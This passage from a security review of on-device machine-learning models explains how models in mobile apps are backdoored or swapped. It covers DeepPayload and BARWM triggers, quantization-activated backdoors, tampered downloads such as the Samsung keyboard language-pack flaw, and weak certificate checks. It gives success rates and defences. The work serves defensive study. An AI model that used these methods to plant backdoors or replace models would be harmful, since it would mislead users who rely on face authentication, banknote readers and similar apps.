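which is the original answer. With the printed formula, x = 0.2 would give m = 1, and the model would call this cat a dog as well. A detector that outputs probabilities almost never gives exactly 0, so the backdoor would go off on nearly every picture. The altered models in the experiments behaved normally most of the time, so the error is probably only in the printed formula and not in the code that the researchers ran.

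### How often the trigger works

To test the detector, Li and colleagues asked 30 people to each take 12 photographs of indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and faces. Some photographs had no trigger, and the rest included a warning icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T or a face mask. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of triggers it detected.

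| Trigger | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning icon on a phone | 97.4% | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten T | 98.0% | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 85.7% | 73.2% | 81.0% |

The easiest trigger, an icon, sets off the backdoor in 89.3% of the photographs that contain it (the recall). The abstract gives the rate as 93.5%, but that is the overall accuracy for the icon, which also counts photographs with no trigger in them. The figures for the icon fit a test of 170 photographs, 84 with the icon and 86 without, in which the detector caught 75 of the 84 and gave two false alarms. That makes 159 correct answers out of 170, or 93.5%, but 84 of the 159 were for photographs without the icon.

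The handwritten T worked only 58.1% of the time. This limits the attack, because a pen mark or a mask is much less conspicuous than a warning icon on a phone. But an attacker who can choose the trigger's size, angle and lighting can do better than the volunteers did, and one who can try again may not need a high success rate. More example photographs also help, although for the icon the benefit was small beyond about ten.

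The altered models were otherwise hard to tell from the originals. On five common image classifiers, accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. The loss came from false alarms, when the detector replaced a correct answer with the attacker's. The extra delay was below 2 milliseconds on a Linux server. It might be somewhat longer on a phone, but it's unlikely to be noticeable for such a small network.

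### Putting altered models back into apps

Li and colleagues then tried the attack on real apps. They collected 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite model. An automatic process unpacked each of these apps, altered its model and repackaged the app. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the repackaged app could still be used normally without crashing, and 54 of the 116 met this standard. These included 21 apps with more than 100,000 downloads, one of them a payment app with more than 100 million.

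The other 62 failed for four reasons. Thirty-four apps had some defence against repackaging. In 18, the tool couldn't decode the model, perhaps because the developer used a custom format. Eight had models, such as those for speech or text, that didn't take colour images, and two used a number format for images that the detector couldn't handle.

Li and colleagues regard only the defences against repackaging as a real obstacle, and expect better tools to overcome the other 28 failures. If all 28 were overcome, the attack would work on 82 of the 116 apps, or 71%. That figure is probably too high, because an app whose model the tool couldn't decode may also have a defence against repackaging that the experiment never reached.

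In a typical defence, the app checks the signature on its own package when it starts and shuts down if the signature doesn't belong to the original developer. This stops an automatic process, but the check is part of the app, so a person who is already rewriting the package can look for it and remove it. The experiment didn't test how long that would take. The 34 apps resisted a tool that didn't try to defeat their defences, and a determined attacker might get into some of them.

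The researchers looked at three of the altered apps more closely. A traffic-sign app identified a stop sign with a sticker on it as "no stopping". A face-authentication app accepted a person holding a handwritten sign as somebody else. An app that reads out the value of banknotes for people with visual impairments identified a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

### Getting the altered app to a victim

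The researchers did all this on their own equipment, and getting an altered app onto a victim's phone is much harder. The altered app carries the attacker's signature, so it can't be installed as an update to the genuine one, and the victim has to install it separately. Li and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker can replace the app's model, so their 46.6% success rate measures how many apps keep working after the change, not how many users an attacker could reach.

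This affects the three examples differently. The traffic-sign app in their list had only a little over a thousand downloads, so a driver passing a random stop sign with a sticker on it would almost never be using even the genuine app, let alone the altered one. The banknote app is more worrying, since an attacker who knows a blind person could offer to install the altered version for them and then pay with marked notes. For the face-authentication app, the attacker would first use a copy of the model to turn a photograph of the owner into the list of numbers by which the app recognises them, and then use those numbers as the fixed answer. But removing the genuine app erases its data, so the owner would probably have to register their face again in the altered app. If the app guards something on the phone itself, the attacker would also need physical access to the phone.

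Someone who can get a victim to install an altered app could also change its code. One reason to change the model instead is that the change is harder to detect. Li and colleagues submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, and it flagged none of them. They had expected this, since most antivirus programs look for suspicious code and DeepPayload leaves the code unchanged.

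However, changing the app's code may work on more apps than changing the model. The image-preparation attack described earlier, from *Beyond the Model* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), succeeded on a much larger share of apps than DeepPayload's 46.6%. The samples differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but unknown model formats don't stop an attacker who never opens the model file.

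### Changing weights without adding a branch

DeepPayload adds a branch running from the model's input to its output, which is obvious to anyone who opens the altered model in a viewer. Li and colleagues themselves suggest scanning for such structures. BARWM, an attack that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds no such branch because it changes only the model's weights.

To do so, the attacker has to make the model trainable again. BARWM reads the type and settings of each layer from the model file, builds the same layers in Keras, a library for training neural networks, and copies the weights across. It then checks that both versions give the same outputs. The attacker doesn't have the original training images, but apps often include a text file listing the model's labels, so the attacker can collect new pictures that match them. The attacker then adds the trigger to some of these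 pictures, gives those pictures false labels, retrains the model, and converts it back into a mobile format.

The trigger is also less visible than a sticker. A separate network hides a short text in each picture by slightly changing its pixels. The changes differ from picture to picture, so the trigger is hard to find, both for a person and for a program looking for a repeated pattern. It is also harder to use than a sticker, which only has to be in the camera's view, because BARWM's attacker has to pass each picture through the hiding network before the app receives it. The method is based on a technique designed to survive printing and photographing, so a printed picture might work, but the attack results come from digitally altered test images.

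Wei and colleagues could work out the labels for 11 of the 89 models they had extracted. These models identify things like retinal diseases, traffic signs, banknotes and rotten fruit. They tried four attacks on each and obtained these averages:

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.22% | – |
| BadNets | 90.83% | 95.34% |
| Faint random noise as trigger | 90.98% | 95.64% |
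| DeepPayload, as rebuilt by Wei and colleagues | 87.90% | 83.88% |
| BARWM | 91.15% | 96.38% |

BARWM succeeded 12.5 percentage points more often than DeepPayload, but only about one point more often than BadNets, which uses a plain white square as its trigger. Most of the advantage over DeepPayload therefore seems to come from retraining the model, which all three attacks other than DeepPayload do. BARWM's hidden text mainly makes the trigger harder to see.

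The comparison with DeepPayload may also be unfair. In a separate test on standard models, Wei and colleagues found that DeepPayload reduced the accuracy of two large classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, by 36.72 and 35.04 percentage points. Li and colleagues had measured a loss of 0.9 points for each. Wei and colleagues suggest that the added branch may disrupt the way these deeper models extract features. That is hard to reconcile with the design, because the branch runs beside the original layers and doesn't change their calculations. Accuracy should fall only when the detector gives a false alarm, and ResNet50's drop from 68.08% to 31.36% would mean false alarms on roughly half of all clean images. The rebuilt detector used the handwritten T, the trigger with the lowest recall in the original study, and it may have received images with pixel values on the wrong scale for those two models.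 The losses probably reflect the rebuilt version more than DeepPayload itself.

BARWM's results come from models on a server, not from repackaged apps on phones, so they don't show how many apps would accept the altered files. Keeping the model's structure intact hides the change only from someone who has no original to compare with, because changing even one weight changes the file's hash, as adding a branch does.

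TYPHON, from 2026, also changes weights but doesn't retrain the model. It rebuilds the model in an editable form, calculates new values for selected weights and writes them in. The altered model can perform badly or contain a backdoor, and it should still behave normally on ordinary inputs. If this works as described, the attacker no longer needs a large set of suitable pictures for retraining. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON as the first practical attack of its kind on mobile models, though Huang also led the work on it. They give no success rates for it, so their account doesn't establish whether it works better than BARWM or on more apps.

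Some indirect evidence suggests that the general approach works. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to protect models. Its tool rewrites some of a finished model's weights to add a watermark, a hidden response that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. The tool worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81%), and the failures came from defences against repackaging and from unfamiliar decryption methods. When the tool had no label data, the watermark sometimes reduced the model's accuracy, by as much as 12.76%. An attacker might run into the same problem, and a model that suddenly makes many more mistakes is likely to attract attention.

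All of these attackers would still have to get an altered app onto the victim's phone, but an attacker who tampers with the model before the developer bundles it would not. Many developers start from public models, and the survey by Huang and colleagues describes a backdoor that can be hidden in such a model. The model behaves normally at full precision, so a developer who tests it finds nothing wrong. Quantization, which rounds the weights to 8 bits for the phone, then activates the backdoor. The developer puts the model in the package and signs it with the genuine key, and every user receives it as an ordinary update.

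## Models the app downloads for itself

To replace a bundled model, an attacker usually has to persuade somebody to install a fake app. If the app downloads its own model, the victim can keep the genuine app, and the attacker only has to change the file it downloads. They can do this in transit if the app doesn't use TLS or uses it badly, or on the server, which TLS doesn't protect.

### From version check to loaded model

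The app begins by contacting the server to find out whether there is a newer model. Over plain HTTP, the unencrypted form of web traffic, anyone on the network path can read the request and rewrite the reply. They can hide an update so that the phone keeps an old model, or announce one that the developer never released. TLS prevents both, but it can't stop an attacker from cutting the connection. It also normally leaves the server's name visible, so an attacker can block the model server and leave the rest of the app working. According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, Android 17 encrypts the name for apps that target it, if the server and the app's networking library both support this. (An app "targets" an Android version when its developer declares that they built it for that version. Many of Android's security defaults depend on this declaration.)

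If there is an update, the app reads a manifest, such as the version record in xckevin's system, to find the file's address and SHA-256 checksum. The published example is unsigned, so someone who can rewrite it can send the app to another address and supply the matching checksum for the file there.

The app then downloads the model file, and a developer might protect only one of these two transfers. If the manifest comes over TLS and the file over plain HTTP, an attacker can copy or damage the file, but a substitute will fail the checksum. Using TLS only for the file gives almost no protection, because an attacker can rewrite the manifest to give the address of their own server. That server has a valid certificate in its own name, so the phone sets up a secure connection to it.

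The file may be an archive that the app has to unpack. The name of each entry in a ZIP archive can include a path, and "../" in a path means "go up one folder". If the app adds that name to the path of its model folder without checking it, it can write the file outside that folder. Android Developers' *Zip Path Traversal* warns that Java's standard ZIP library doesn't check for this, and advises developers to confirm that each file will land inside the intended folder before extracting it. According to a comment in the Android source code, in a copy published by the e Foundation, the ZIP functions reject any entry whose path contains ".." or starts with "/" if the app targets Android 14 or later. TLS stops a network attacker from inserting such an entry, but it doesn't help if the archive was already malicious when it left the server.

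Once the app has saved the model in private storage, a network attacker can no longer reach it. But if the model was altered during the download, a few minutes on a hostile Wi-Fi network could leave the phone with the altered file until the next successful update, however secure its later connections are.

Finally, the runtime loads whatever is in the folder. Android 14 introduced protections for Java code that an app loads while running, and Android 17 extends them to native libraries, which the app must mark as read-only before loading. These rules don't cover model files, because they apply to code and a model file is data.

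xckevin's app can also withdraw a model that turns out badly. The server can order a return to the previous version, and the app goes back by itself after three crashes in a row or when the output is obviously wrong, such as an all-black image. This is sensible engineering against accidents. But a model with a backdoor like DeepPayload's works normally almost all the time, so it would probably never trigger a rollback. An attacker who could forge the server's orders might even use a rollback to bring back an old model with a known flaw.

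### The language packs on Samsung's keyboard

Ryan Welton, a researcher at the mobile security company NowSecure, found several of these weaknesses together in the keyboard on Samsung's phones. Samsung built the keyboard with software from SwiftKey, which specialised in predicting the next word. The keyboard downloaded a separate pack for each language. NowSecure's *Remote Code Execution as System User on Samsung Phones* (2015) lists the contents of the Azerbaijani pack: two files of 0.6 MB and 1.5 MB with the extensions .lm1 and .lm3, and three tiny files for things like punctuation.

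"lm" presumably stands for "language model". SwiftKey's predictions at the time came from an n-gram model with some further learning on top, as Engadget's *SwiftKey's latest keyboard is powered by a neural network* (2015) explains. An n-gram model estimates how likely a word is from how often it followed the previous words in a large body of text:

P(next word | previous words) ≈ count(previous words followed by next word) ÷ count(previous words)

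If "thank" appears 1,000 times in the text and "you" comes next 900 times, the model gives "you" a probability of 0.9 after "thank". So a language pack was a trained model in the sense that it held numbers learned from data, which separate code on the phone used to make predictions. It wasn't a neural network; SwiftKey's first neural keyboard came out that October, a few months after NowSecure published its findings.

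#### A hash that anyone could rewrite

The keyboard fetched its language packs over plain HTTP, so Welton tried replacing one in transit. This failed because the keyboard had already downloaded a manifest listing each pack's address and SHA-1 hash, and it only unpacked files whose hashes matched. But the manifest also came over plain HTTP, and when Welton rewrote it to include the hash of his own file, the keyboard accepted the file.

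The failure is easy to see if you write the check down. Let H be the hash function, z the genuine pack and h = H(z) the value in the genuine manifest. The app accepts a file f if

H(f) = h

An attacker who can change only the file needs a different file with the same hash as z, which a good hash function makes practically impossible to find. An attacker who can also change the manifest sends their own file, z\*, and replaces h with H(z\*). The check then becomes

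H(z\*) = H(z\*)

which is true for any file whatsoever. SHA-1 has known weaknesses, but they had nothing to do with this, and SHA-256 would have failed in exactly the same way. A hash like this catches downloads damaged by accident. To catch an attacker, the app has to get the expected value by a route that the attacker can't alter, such as inside the signed app package or over a properly checked TLS connection.

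The missing TLS did not by itself prove a flaw. Naked Security (2015), a blog run by the security company Sophos, pointed out that Samsung could have signed the packs and had the phone verify the signature. This would have protected the packs from tampering even over plain HTTP, though anyone on the network could still have copied them.

#### From a language pack to control of the phone

At this point, an attacker could have changed which words the keyboard suggested. Welton went further by adding a file to the archive with a path that led out of the language folder. When the keyboard unpacked the archive, it wrote the file to that path.

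This would have had limited effect in an ordinary app, because Android confines each app to its own storage. But Samsung had signed its keyboard with its own key and ran it as the "system" user, which NowSecure calls "a notch short of being root", so the keyboard could write to many places that are closed to other apps.

The keyboard's own folder contained no executable code to overwrite, so Welton turned to the cache where Android kept prepared copies of apps' code. The system user owned the files there. He overwrote the copy belonging to a preinstalled Samsung test app that starts automatically when the phone restarts. After the next restart, the phone ran Welton's code with system privileges. The cached copy included a checksum and a date, but these were meant to detect outdated copies, and Welton filled in values that would pass the check.

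System privileges mattered because they turned a misplaced file into control of much of the phone, but an attacker doesn't always need them to execute code. Welton (2015) explains in the slides for a conference talk, *Remotely Abusing Android*, that some apps keep part of their executable code in a folder they can write to, so an attacker can overwrite that code by writing only within the app's storage.

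SwiftKey said its own apps, on Google Play and Apple's App Store, weren't affected. But NowSecure said the Google Play version would also let a remote attacker write files, though without the privileges that the attack on Samsung's keyboard relied on. Welton made a similar claim about the iOS version in his slides. If NowSecure was right, that access would have been enough to replace the model, since the language files were in the app's own storage.

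The altered model and the code execution have separate vulnerability records. CVE-2015-4641 covers the misleading path and the code execution it led to. CVE-2015-4640 covers changing language packs over HTTP, and INCIBE's *CVE-2015-4640* (2015), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates its severity at 2.9 out of 10, or "low". That rating seems fair for a keyboard that might suggest the wrong word, but the same flaw in an app that downloads a face-authentication model could let an attacker decide whose face it accepts.

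Welton added his file to the original language pack and could leave the prediction files unchanged, so his attack didn't involve an altered model either. The attack shows that an outsider could replace a downloaded model on a phone they had never touched, but not how well an altered model would have worked.

#### 600 million phones, one check every eight hours

NowSecure estimated that the flaw exposed more than 600 million phones, a figure repeated by SecurityWeek's *Keyboard Bug Puts Millions of Samsung Galaxy Phones at Risk* and many others. Android Police's *PSA SwiftKey security flaw impacting 600 million phones is already fixed* (2015) responded "Well, maybe" and questioned whether the attack fully worked on newer phones. Welton's slides resolve at least some of that doubt. They show that a fully updated Galaxy S6 was still vulnerable when he tested it on 15 June 2015, the day before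 the flaw became public.

The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, was less alarmed. In its note on the case, *Samsung Galaxy S phones fail to properly validate SwiftKey language pack updates*, Land (2015) writes that the attack "may have a low likelihood of occurring" because the keyboard appeared to check for updates only every eight hours.

NowSecure counted phones with the flaw, whereas CERT judged how often an attacker would be in a position to exploit it, so both could be right. Suppose a phone checks once every eight hours and its owner spends an hour on the attacker's Wi-Fi. The chance of a check during that hour is about 1 in 8. That is low for a single target, but if 200 vulnerable phones each spend an hour on the network, the attacker can expect about 25 checks. The keyboard also requested the manifest when the user first opened it after a restart,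 which gave attackers more chances. Someone who controls the victim's home router or mobile network will see nearly all of the phone's requests, so CERT's argument holds only for chance encounters, such as in a café.

How often an attacker gets an opportunity depends on how the developer schedules downloads. xckevin's app normally downloads models only when the phone is on Wi-Fi and charging, with its screen off. These conditions are meant to save the user's battery and mobile data, but they probably also mean most downloads happen at home overnight, out of reach of whoever runs the Wi-Fi in a café.

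Samsung's *Information Regarding the Keyboard Security Issue and Our Device Policy Update* (2015) also called a successful attack unlikely and said that the attacker and the user had to be physically on the same unprotected network during a language update. NowSecure's longer list of possible attackers included internet providers and people who redirect a phone's traffic from far away. Samsung added that no customers had reported an attack as of 16 June. This was weak evidence at best, because the flaw had become public only that day and Welton described the attack as invisible to the user.

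Welton says Samsung heard about the keyboard flaw in November 2014 and asked for at least a year to fix it. Most phones had to get the fix as a firmware update through mobile carriers, and some carriers still hadn't sent it out when the flaw became public. Users couldn't uninstall or disable the keyboard, and it kept checking for updates even if they had switched to another keyboard.

### What phones block by default now

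Apps still download language packs this way. Microsoft tells SwiftKey users to update their languages from inside the app. But phones have much safer defaults than they did in 2015. The table is based on Android Developers' *Network security configuration* and Apple's *Preventing Insecure Network Connections*.

| | Android | iOS |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HTTP | Off for apps that target Android 9 or later, unless the developer allows it | Off in Apple's standard interface for loading web addresses, unless the developer declares an exception |
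| Certificates from an issuer that the user has added | Not accepted by apps that target Android 7 or later, unless the developer chooses otherwise | Accepted |
| Certificate pinning | Off unless the developer sets it up | Off unless the developer sets it up |

The Samsung keyboard that Welton examined targeted Android 4.4, so it got none of these protections. If Samsung had targeted a current version, the downloads would have failed during testing and someone would have had to allow HTTP deliberately.

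Some developers do allow plain HTTP. On Android, they can permit it for a single server or for the whole app, and LAC's *Network Communication Requirements* notes that an app can also get around Android's block on it by using lower-level networking functions. Apple's protection, App Transport Security, also doesn't cover lower-level interfaces, such as Apple's Network framework. A developer who wants to turn it off altogether has to justify this to the App Store. One justification Apple will consider is that the server belongs to someone else and doesn't support secure connections, which could apply to an app that gets its models from another company.

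#### Faulty certificate checks

Encryption does little to protect a download if the phone has set up the encrypted connection with an attacker instead of the real server. To avoid this, the app checks that the server's certificate has a valid digital signature, hasn't expired, names the right server, and leads back through a chain of other certificates to an issuer the phone trusts. If the app doesn't check the name, an attacker can use a genuine certificate for a site of their own. If it accepts any issuer, the attacker can issue the certificate themselves.

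These mistakes often begin as shortcuts during development, when the test server may not have a proper certificate. Android has a setting that lets developers trust extra certificates only in test versions of an app. On iOS, while App Transport Security is switched on, an app can make the standard checks stricter but not looser.

Such mistakes used to be common. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) cites work by Fahl and colleagues, who found that 8% of 13,500 popular free Android apps were open to interception, as were 20% of the iOS apps they examined. Both figures predate the current defaults and cover every kind of traffic, so they don't measure the share of model downloads at risk. The same paper cites a study that found many apps loaded program code over insecure channels. Developers who were that careless with code were probably no more careful with data files.

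#### Certificates that the phone shouldn't trust

An app can do every check correctly and still accept the wrong server. Phones come with a list of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for servers' identities. If one of them issues a fraudulent certificate, by mistake or under pressure, an attacker can use it to pose as the model server.

Adding a certificate authority to the phone has much the same effect. A company might do this to inspect its employees' traffic, and a scammer might persuade someone to do it. An Android app that targets a recent version of Android will ignore the added authority unless the developer has chosen to trust it. Apple's standard checks accept authorities that a user or administrator has installed, so an iOS app may need stricter checks of its own.

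Android 17 makes fraudulent certificates harder to use in secret. For apps that target it, the phone by default accepts only certificates that appear in a public log, a requirement called certificate transparency. On Android 16, developers had to opt in. Logging doesn't prevent a certificate authority from issuing a bad certificate, but it gives the domain's owner a chance to notice.

#### Pinning

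A developer who doesn't want to depend on every authority in the list can use certificate pinning. The app then accepts a connection only if the server's certificate chain contains a public key the developer chose in advance. On Android, the developer puts a SHA-256 hash of the key in a configuration file inside the app package, so the package's signature covers the file. The app rejects a fraudulent certificate from another authority because its chain doesn't contain the chosen key.

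Pinning can also block the developer's own server. If the server switches to a key the app doesn't know, the app can't connect until users install an update. Google therefore advises developers to include a backup key. Developers can also set a date after which the app stops checking the pins, but an attacker can then get past them by waiting for that date. When asked for best practices in the Apple developer forum thread *SSL Pinning in iOS Without Bundled Certificates*, an Apple engineer declined to endorse any and called pinning "very much a two-edge sword". Pinning seems especially awkward for model downloads because developers often rent the servers that deliver large files, so another company may decide when the keys change.

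*Okara* (2026) examined apps from the AppChina and AndroZoo collections and found pinning that was faulty or could be bypassed in a "non-trivial fraction" of popular apps. It describes these flaws as less practical for attackers than other TLS flaws. This makes sense because an app with broken pinning may still make all the ordinary certificate checks, and to pass those an outsider would need a fraudulent certificate or an extra certificate authority that the device trusts.

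### Intercepting your own traffic

The phone's owner is best placed to get around pinning. They can install a certificate authority, change the app to accept it, and capture the model as it downloads. They can use the same software that Welton used against the Samsung keyboard, but they get only a copy of the model.

Attackers may not need to intercept the download. *Encryption and Real Time Decryption for protecting Machine Learning models* (2021) considers downloading a model into the app's own directory as a way to protect it, but rejects the idea because anyone with a rooted phone can take the file from there. TLS doesn't prevent this, because it delivers a readable file to the phone.

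Someone who intercepts an app's model on their own phone, using a certificate they installed, has shown only that the model can be copied. To show that an outsider could replace it, they would need to use a phone with normal settings and an unmodified app. Welton's test came much closer to this, because a vulnerable phone only had to join his Wi-Fi network and the keyboard completed the remaining steps automatically.

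### When the server sends the wrong model

Vulners' copy of *CVE-2015-4641*, the record for the misleading path, describes an attacker who controls SwiftKey's download domain. This is a broader threat than a fake Wi-Fi access point. If Samsung had moved every download to TLS, it would have stopped attackers on public Wi-Fi, but anyone who had taken over the server could still have sent a malicious pack to every phone that requested one.

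An intruder can replace a model without a stolen password if the developer has accidentally left the cloud storage folder that holds it (usually called a bucket) open for anyone to write to. TLS doesn't prevent this, even with pinning, because the app is still connecting to the real server, which has the real key.

A checksum helps only if the intruder can't change it too. In xckevin's system, the checksum is in the version record, while the patches are on a separate delivery network. A deliberate change to a patch would probably fail, as the accidental one did, because the finished model would have the wrong checksum. But an intruder who could also edit the version record could supply a matching checksum, as Welton did. Developers who publish both with the same account or automatic tool get little benefit from keeping them apart. A signature made with a key that isn't on any of these systems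 would be much harder to get around.

Apps that download from a public model repository depend on even more people. The model's publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account, can replace the file without asking the app's developer. If the app always requests the newest version, the change reaches users before the developer has seen it. Requesting one fixed version is safer, especially if the app package contains the expected hash, but the developer then has to release an app update for each new model, which many developers were trying to avoid.

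A compromised server reaches far more people than a hostile network does, and an intruder can also choose which of them to attack. xckevin's server sends each new model to 1% of users first and can give different versions to different groups, which limits the damage from an ordinary mistake. An intruder could use the same feature to send an altered model to a few chosen phones and the genuine one to everyone else, including any researcher who downloads a copy to check it.

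## Models supplied by the app store or the operating system

A developer who doesn't want to run a download server can use Google or Apple instead. The app store can host a model that the developer made. The developer still chooses the model, and the store has to deliver it unchanged. Alternatively, the operating system can supply a model that many apps share. Google or Apple then chooses the model, updates it and decides which apps may use it.

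| Service | What vouches for the file | Where the file is | Who can change it | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play AI pack, install-time | The package signature | Installed with the app | The developer, with a new app version | 1.5 GB per pack; 4 GB including the app's modules |
| Google Play AI pack, fast-follow or on-demand | Google Play's download system | The app's internal storage | The developer, with a new app version | 1.5 GB per pack; 4 GB for all such packs |
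| Apple-hosted asset pack | Apple's download system | On the phone, managed by the system | The developer, with an upload to Apple | 200 GB and 200 packs per app |
| Gemini Nano through AICore | Google | Under the control of a system service | Google | None for the app |
| Apple's system language model | Apple | Under the control of the operating system | Apple | None for the app |

Google and Apple publish the limits in the table. Google's limits apply to the compressed download, and they are higher for some games and for Android XR apps.

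### AI packs on Google Play

An AI pack is a container for models that a developer uploads to Google Play together with the app. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* describes three ways to deliver one. Google Play installs an install-time pack as an APK, so the model is available at first launch and Android checks the pack's signature. A fast-follow pack starts downloading automatically after the app is installed, so the user may open the app before the model has arrived. An on-demand pack downloads when the app requests it.

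For apps uploaded in this format, Google Play builds the packages that phones install and also signs them, with a key that Google holds. To change the model, an intruder would now need the developer's Play account and the separate key the developer uses to sign uploads, instead of access to a rented server.

Google's guide is less clear about what protects fast-follow and on-demand packs after delivery. It tells developers to open the downloaded model with ordinary file operations, and its steps don't include checking a signature or hash. Google Play presumably verifies the download, but the guide doesn't explain how, or whether anything checks the file again later. Because an app can write to its own internal storage, a flaw like the misleading path in the Samsung keyboard's language pack could let an attacker overwrite a model that Google Play had delivered correctly.

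This protection makes updates slower, because Google Play updates AI packs only together with the app. A developer can't replace a bad model within minutes, as xckevin could. He also points out that many channels outside Google Play don't offer packs. If someone installed the app from elsewhere, Google Play asks them to confirm the download, and confirming also updates the app. Android would refuse that update if the app had been altered and signed with another key, but whoever distributes the altered app can put a model in its package instead.

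The size limit is a bigger problem for language models. Google Play allows 1.5 GB for each downloaded pack, up from 512 MB in an earlier version of Google's *Play Asset Delivery*, but Gemma 4 E2B is 2.58 GB. *Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* (2026) reports that Google Play rejected packs containing Gemma models because of this limit. Two packs of 1.29 GB each would fit. But if the runtime needs a single file, the app has to join the halves, and the halves and the joined file together take up about 5.2 GB until the app deletes the halves. Google Play's checks on the two packs also don't cover the joined file, because the app created it.

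A developer can send different models to different phones, depending on their memory, chip or make, so a cheap phone doesn't have to download a model it can't run. A researcher with one phone may therefore see only one of several models that the app uses.

### ML Kit and Firebase

ML Kit is Google's library of ready-made features, such as barcode scanning and text recognition. Google's *Reduce the size of your ML Kit Android app's APKs* suggests moving optional features into modules that Google Play delivers on demand. Each module can be up to 200 MB, and Android checks its signature as it does for the rest of the app. Some ML Kit features can instead use models from Google Play services, a Google component shared by many apps. Google Play services downloads and updates these models, so Google decides when they change.

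Firebase, Google's set of online services for app developers, has offered hosting for developers' own TensorFlow Lite models. The developer uploads a new model, and the app downloads it without an app update. Google runs the server, but anyone who takes over the developer's Firebase account can change the model just as quickly. Firebase hosting is therefore more like the downloads in the previous section than an AI pack, although Google provides both.

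### Gemini Nano and AICore

Gemini Nano is Google's language model for phones. Apps reach it through AICore, a system service on Android 14 and later. An app sends AICore a prompt and gets text back, so it never handles the model file. Google says that AICore distributes and updates the model and accepts direct connections only from certain system packages. Google can change the list of those packages only with a full system update.

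AICore also has no direct internet access. It downloads models through a separate app called Private Compute Services, whose source code is public. *Android Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) describes a channel in this app that downloads only "pre-specified global ML models". If "global" means that everyone gets the same file, the channel would make it harder for an intruder to send an altered model to a few chosen phones.

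Google's *About Android AICore* says that the service updates models in the background and keeps the old version for up to three days in case the new one fails. Like xckevin's rollback, this helps with accidental failures but not with a backdoor that stays inactive for three days. Neither this page nor the developer guide explains how the phone authenticates the model file. Neither describes a way for developers to keep a version they have tested, so an app's summaries or suggested replies could change without its developer doing anything.

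### Apple's asset packs and Core ML encryption

Apple's equivalent of the AI pack is the asset pack, part of the Background Assets framework. Apple lists machine-learning models among the things a pack might contain. From iOS 26, Apple can host these packs for apps distributed through the App Store or TestFlight, its service for testing unreleased apps. The system then manages downloads, updates and compression. Apple's *On-demand resources size limits* marks the older on-demand resources system as deprecated from iOS 27 and recommends Background Assets instead.

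Apple's limit of 200 GB per app leaves plenty of room for language models. Packs have their own version numbers, which suggests that developers can update a model without releasing a new version of the app. Developers may still host packs themselves, but then they remain responsible for the server.

Hosting by Apple doesn't hide a model from the phone's owner, but Apple offers encryption in Core ML for that purpose. The developer generates a key in Xcode, Apple's development tool, and Apple keeps a copy on its servers. The app ships with the compiled model encrypted. When the app first loads the model, the phone must be online to fetch the key from Apple. The phone then stores the key securely so that the app can load the model offline later. According to Apple's documentation, the model stays encrypted on disk, and Core ML decrypts it only in memory.

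Core ML encryption stops someone from extracting the model by unpacking the app or copying its files. It doesn't stop an analyst who controls the phone from searching its memory for the model, as Sun and colleagues did on Android, and it doesn't stop anyone from training an imitation on the model's answers. It also doesn't stop someone from altering the app to load a different, unencrypted model.

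### The models inside Apple's operating systems

Apple's Foundation Models framework lets apps use the system's language model, much as AICore does. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) examines what the public documentation for both systems establishes about privacy. Chung and Badhe both work at Google. On a scale from 0 to 3, both systems scored 1 for limiting access to data and 1 for keeping information from different contexts apart. A third dimension, which includes telling users where their data goes, remained undetermined. The method gives a 3 only for controls that somebody has tested, so the low scores don't mean that the systems leak data. The audit also treats each company's update system as trusted, so it doesn't address whether a phone would detect an altered model.

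There is more evidence about the smaller models that Apple's systems use to filter text messages, predict battery charging or rank suggestions. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and components from system images, an old iPhone and a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. Some of Apple's models are on the system volume, the part of storage that holds the operating system. Apple signs this volume, and the device verifies its seal at startup. Other models arrive later through MobileAsset, Apple's download service, which stores them outside the sealed volume. A third mechanism, TrialAssets, lets Apple try out variants independently of the system version.

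A single feature can depend on more than one route. The message filter for Brazilian Portuguese failed to load on the virtual iPhone until MobileAsset delivered a component the filter needed.

#### Changing 16 bytes

Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 items, and their software recognised no encryption in any of them. They then altered a model that decides whether to group events or show the most recent one. Changing 16 bytes of its 208-byte weight file reversed the answer for seven of eight test inputs and turned the eighth into a tie. The code they inspected did not check the weights when the model was loaded.

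The test required a jailbroken device, one with Apple's restrictions removed. The researchers first had to make the sealed volume writable, which they say even an attacker with root access couldn't do on a normal iPhone. Restarting the device restored the original model. The researchers argue that an attacker who controlled the startup process could make the change permanent, but they didn't demonstrate this. They called the model directly and didn't observe a wrong suggestion in any of Apple's own features. They didn't report the missing check to Apple because exploiting it requires root access.

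Apple relies on the seal to protect models on the system volume, and the seal seems to work well against everyone except an attacker who already controls the phone. It doesn't cover the models that MobileAsset downloads. This is the part of Apple's system that most resembles a developer's own download server, and the researchers tested it least. According to the study's threat model, an attacker with root access on a normal iPhone can write outside the sealed volume, but the researchers report no test of whether an altered MobileAsset model would load. They also excluded interception of these downloads.

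The results may not apply to the language model behind Foundation Models either, because the weight files in the collection total 763 MiB, about half of what a model with 3 billion parameters needs at 4 bits per parameter.

### SafetyCore

The clearest test of a system-supplied model on Android examined SafetyCore, a service Google introduced in November 2024. SafetyCore checks images on the phone for nudity and other sensitive content. If it finds any, Google Messages blurs the image and shows a warning. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found an unencrypted TensorFlow Lite model among the files the service had downloaded to a Pixel 6 running Android 15.

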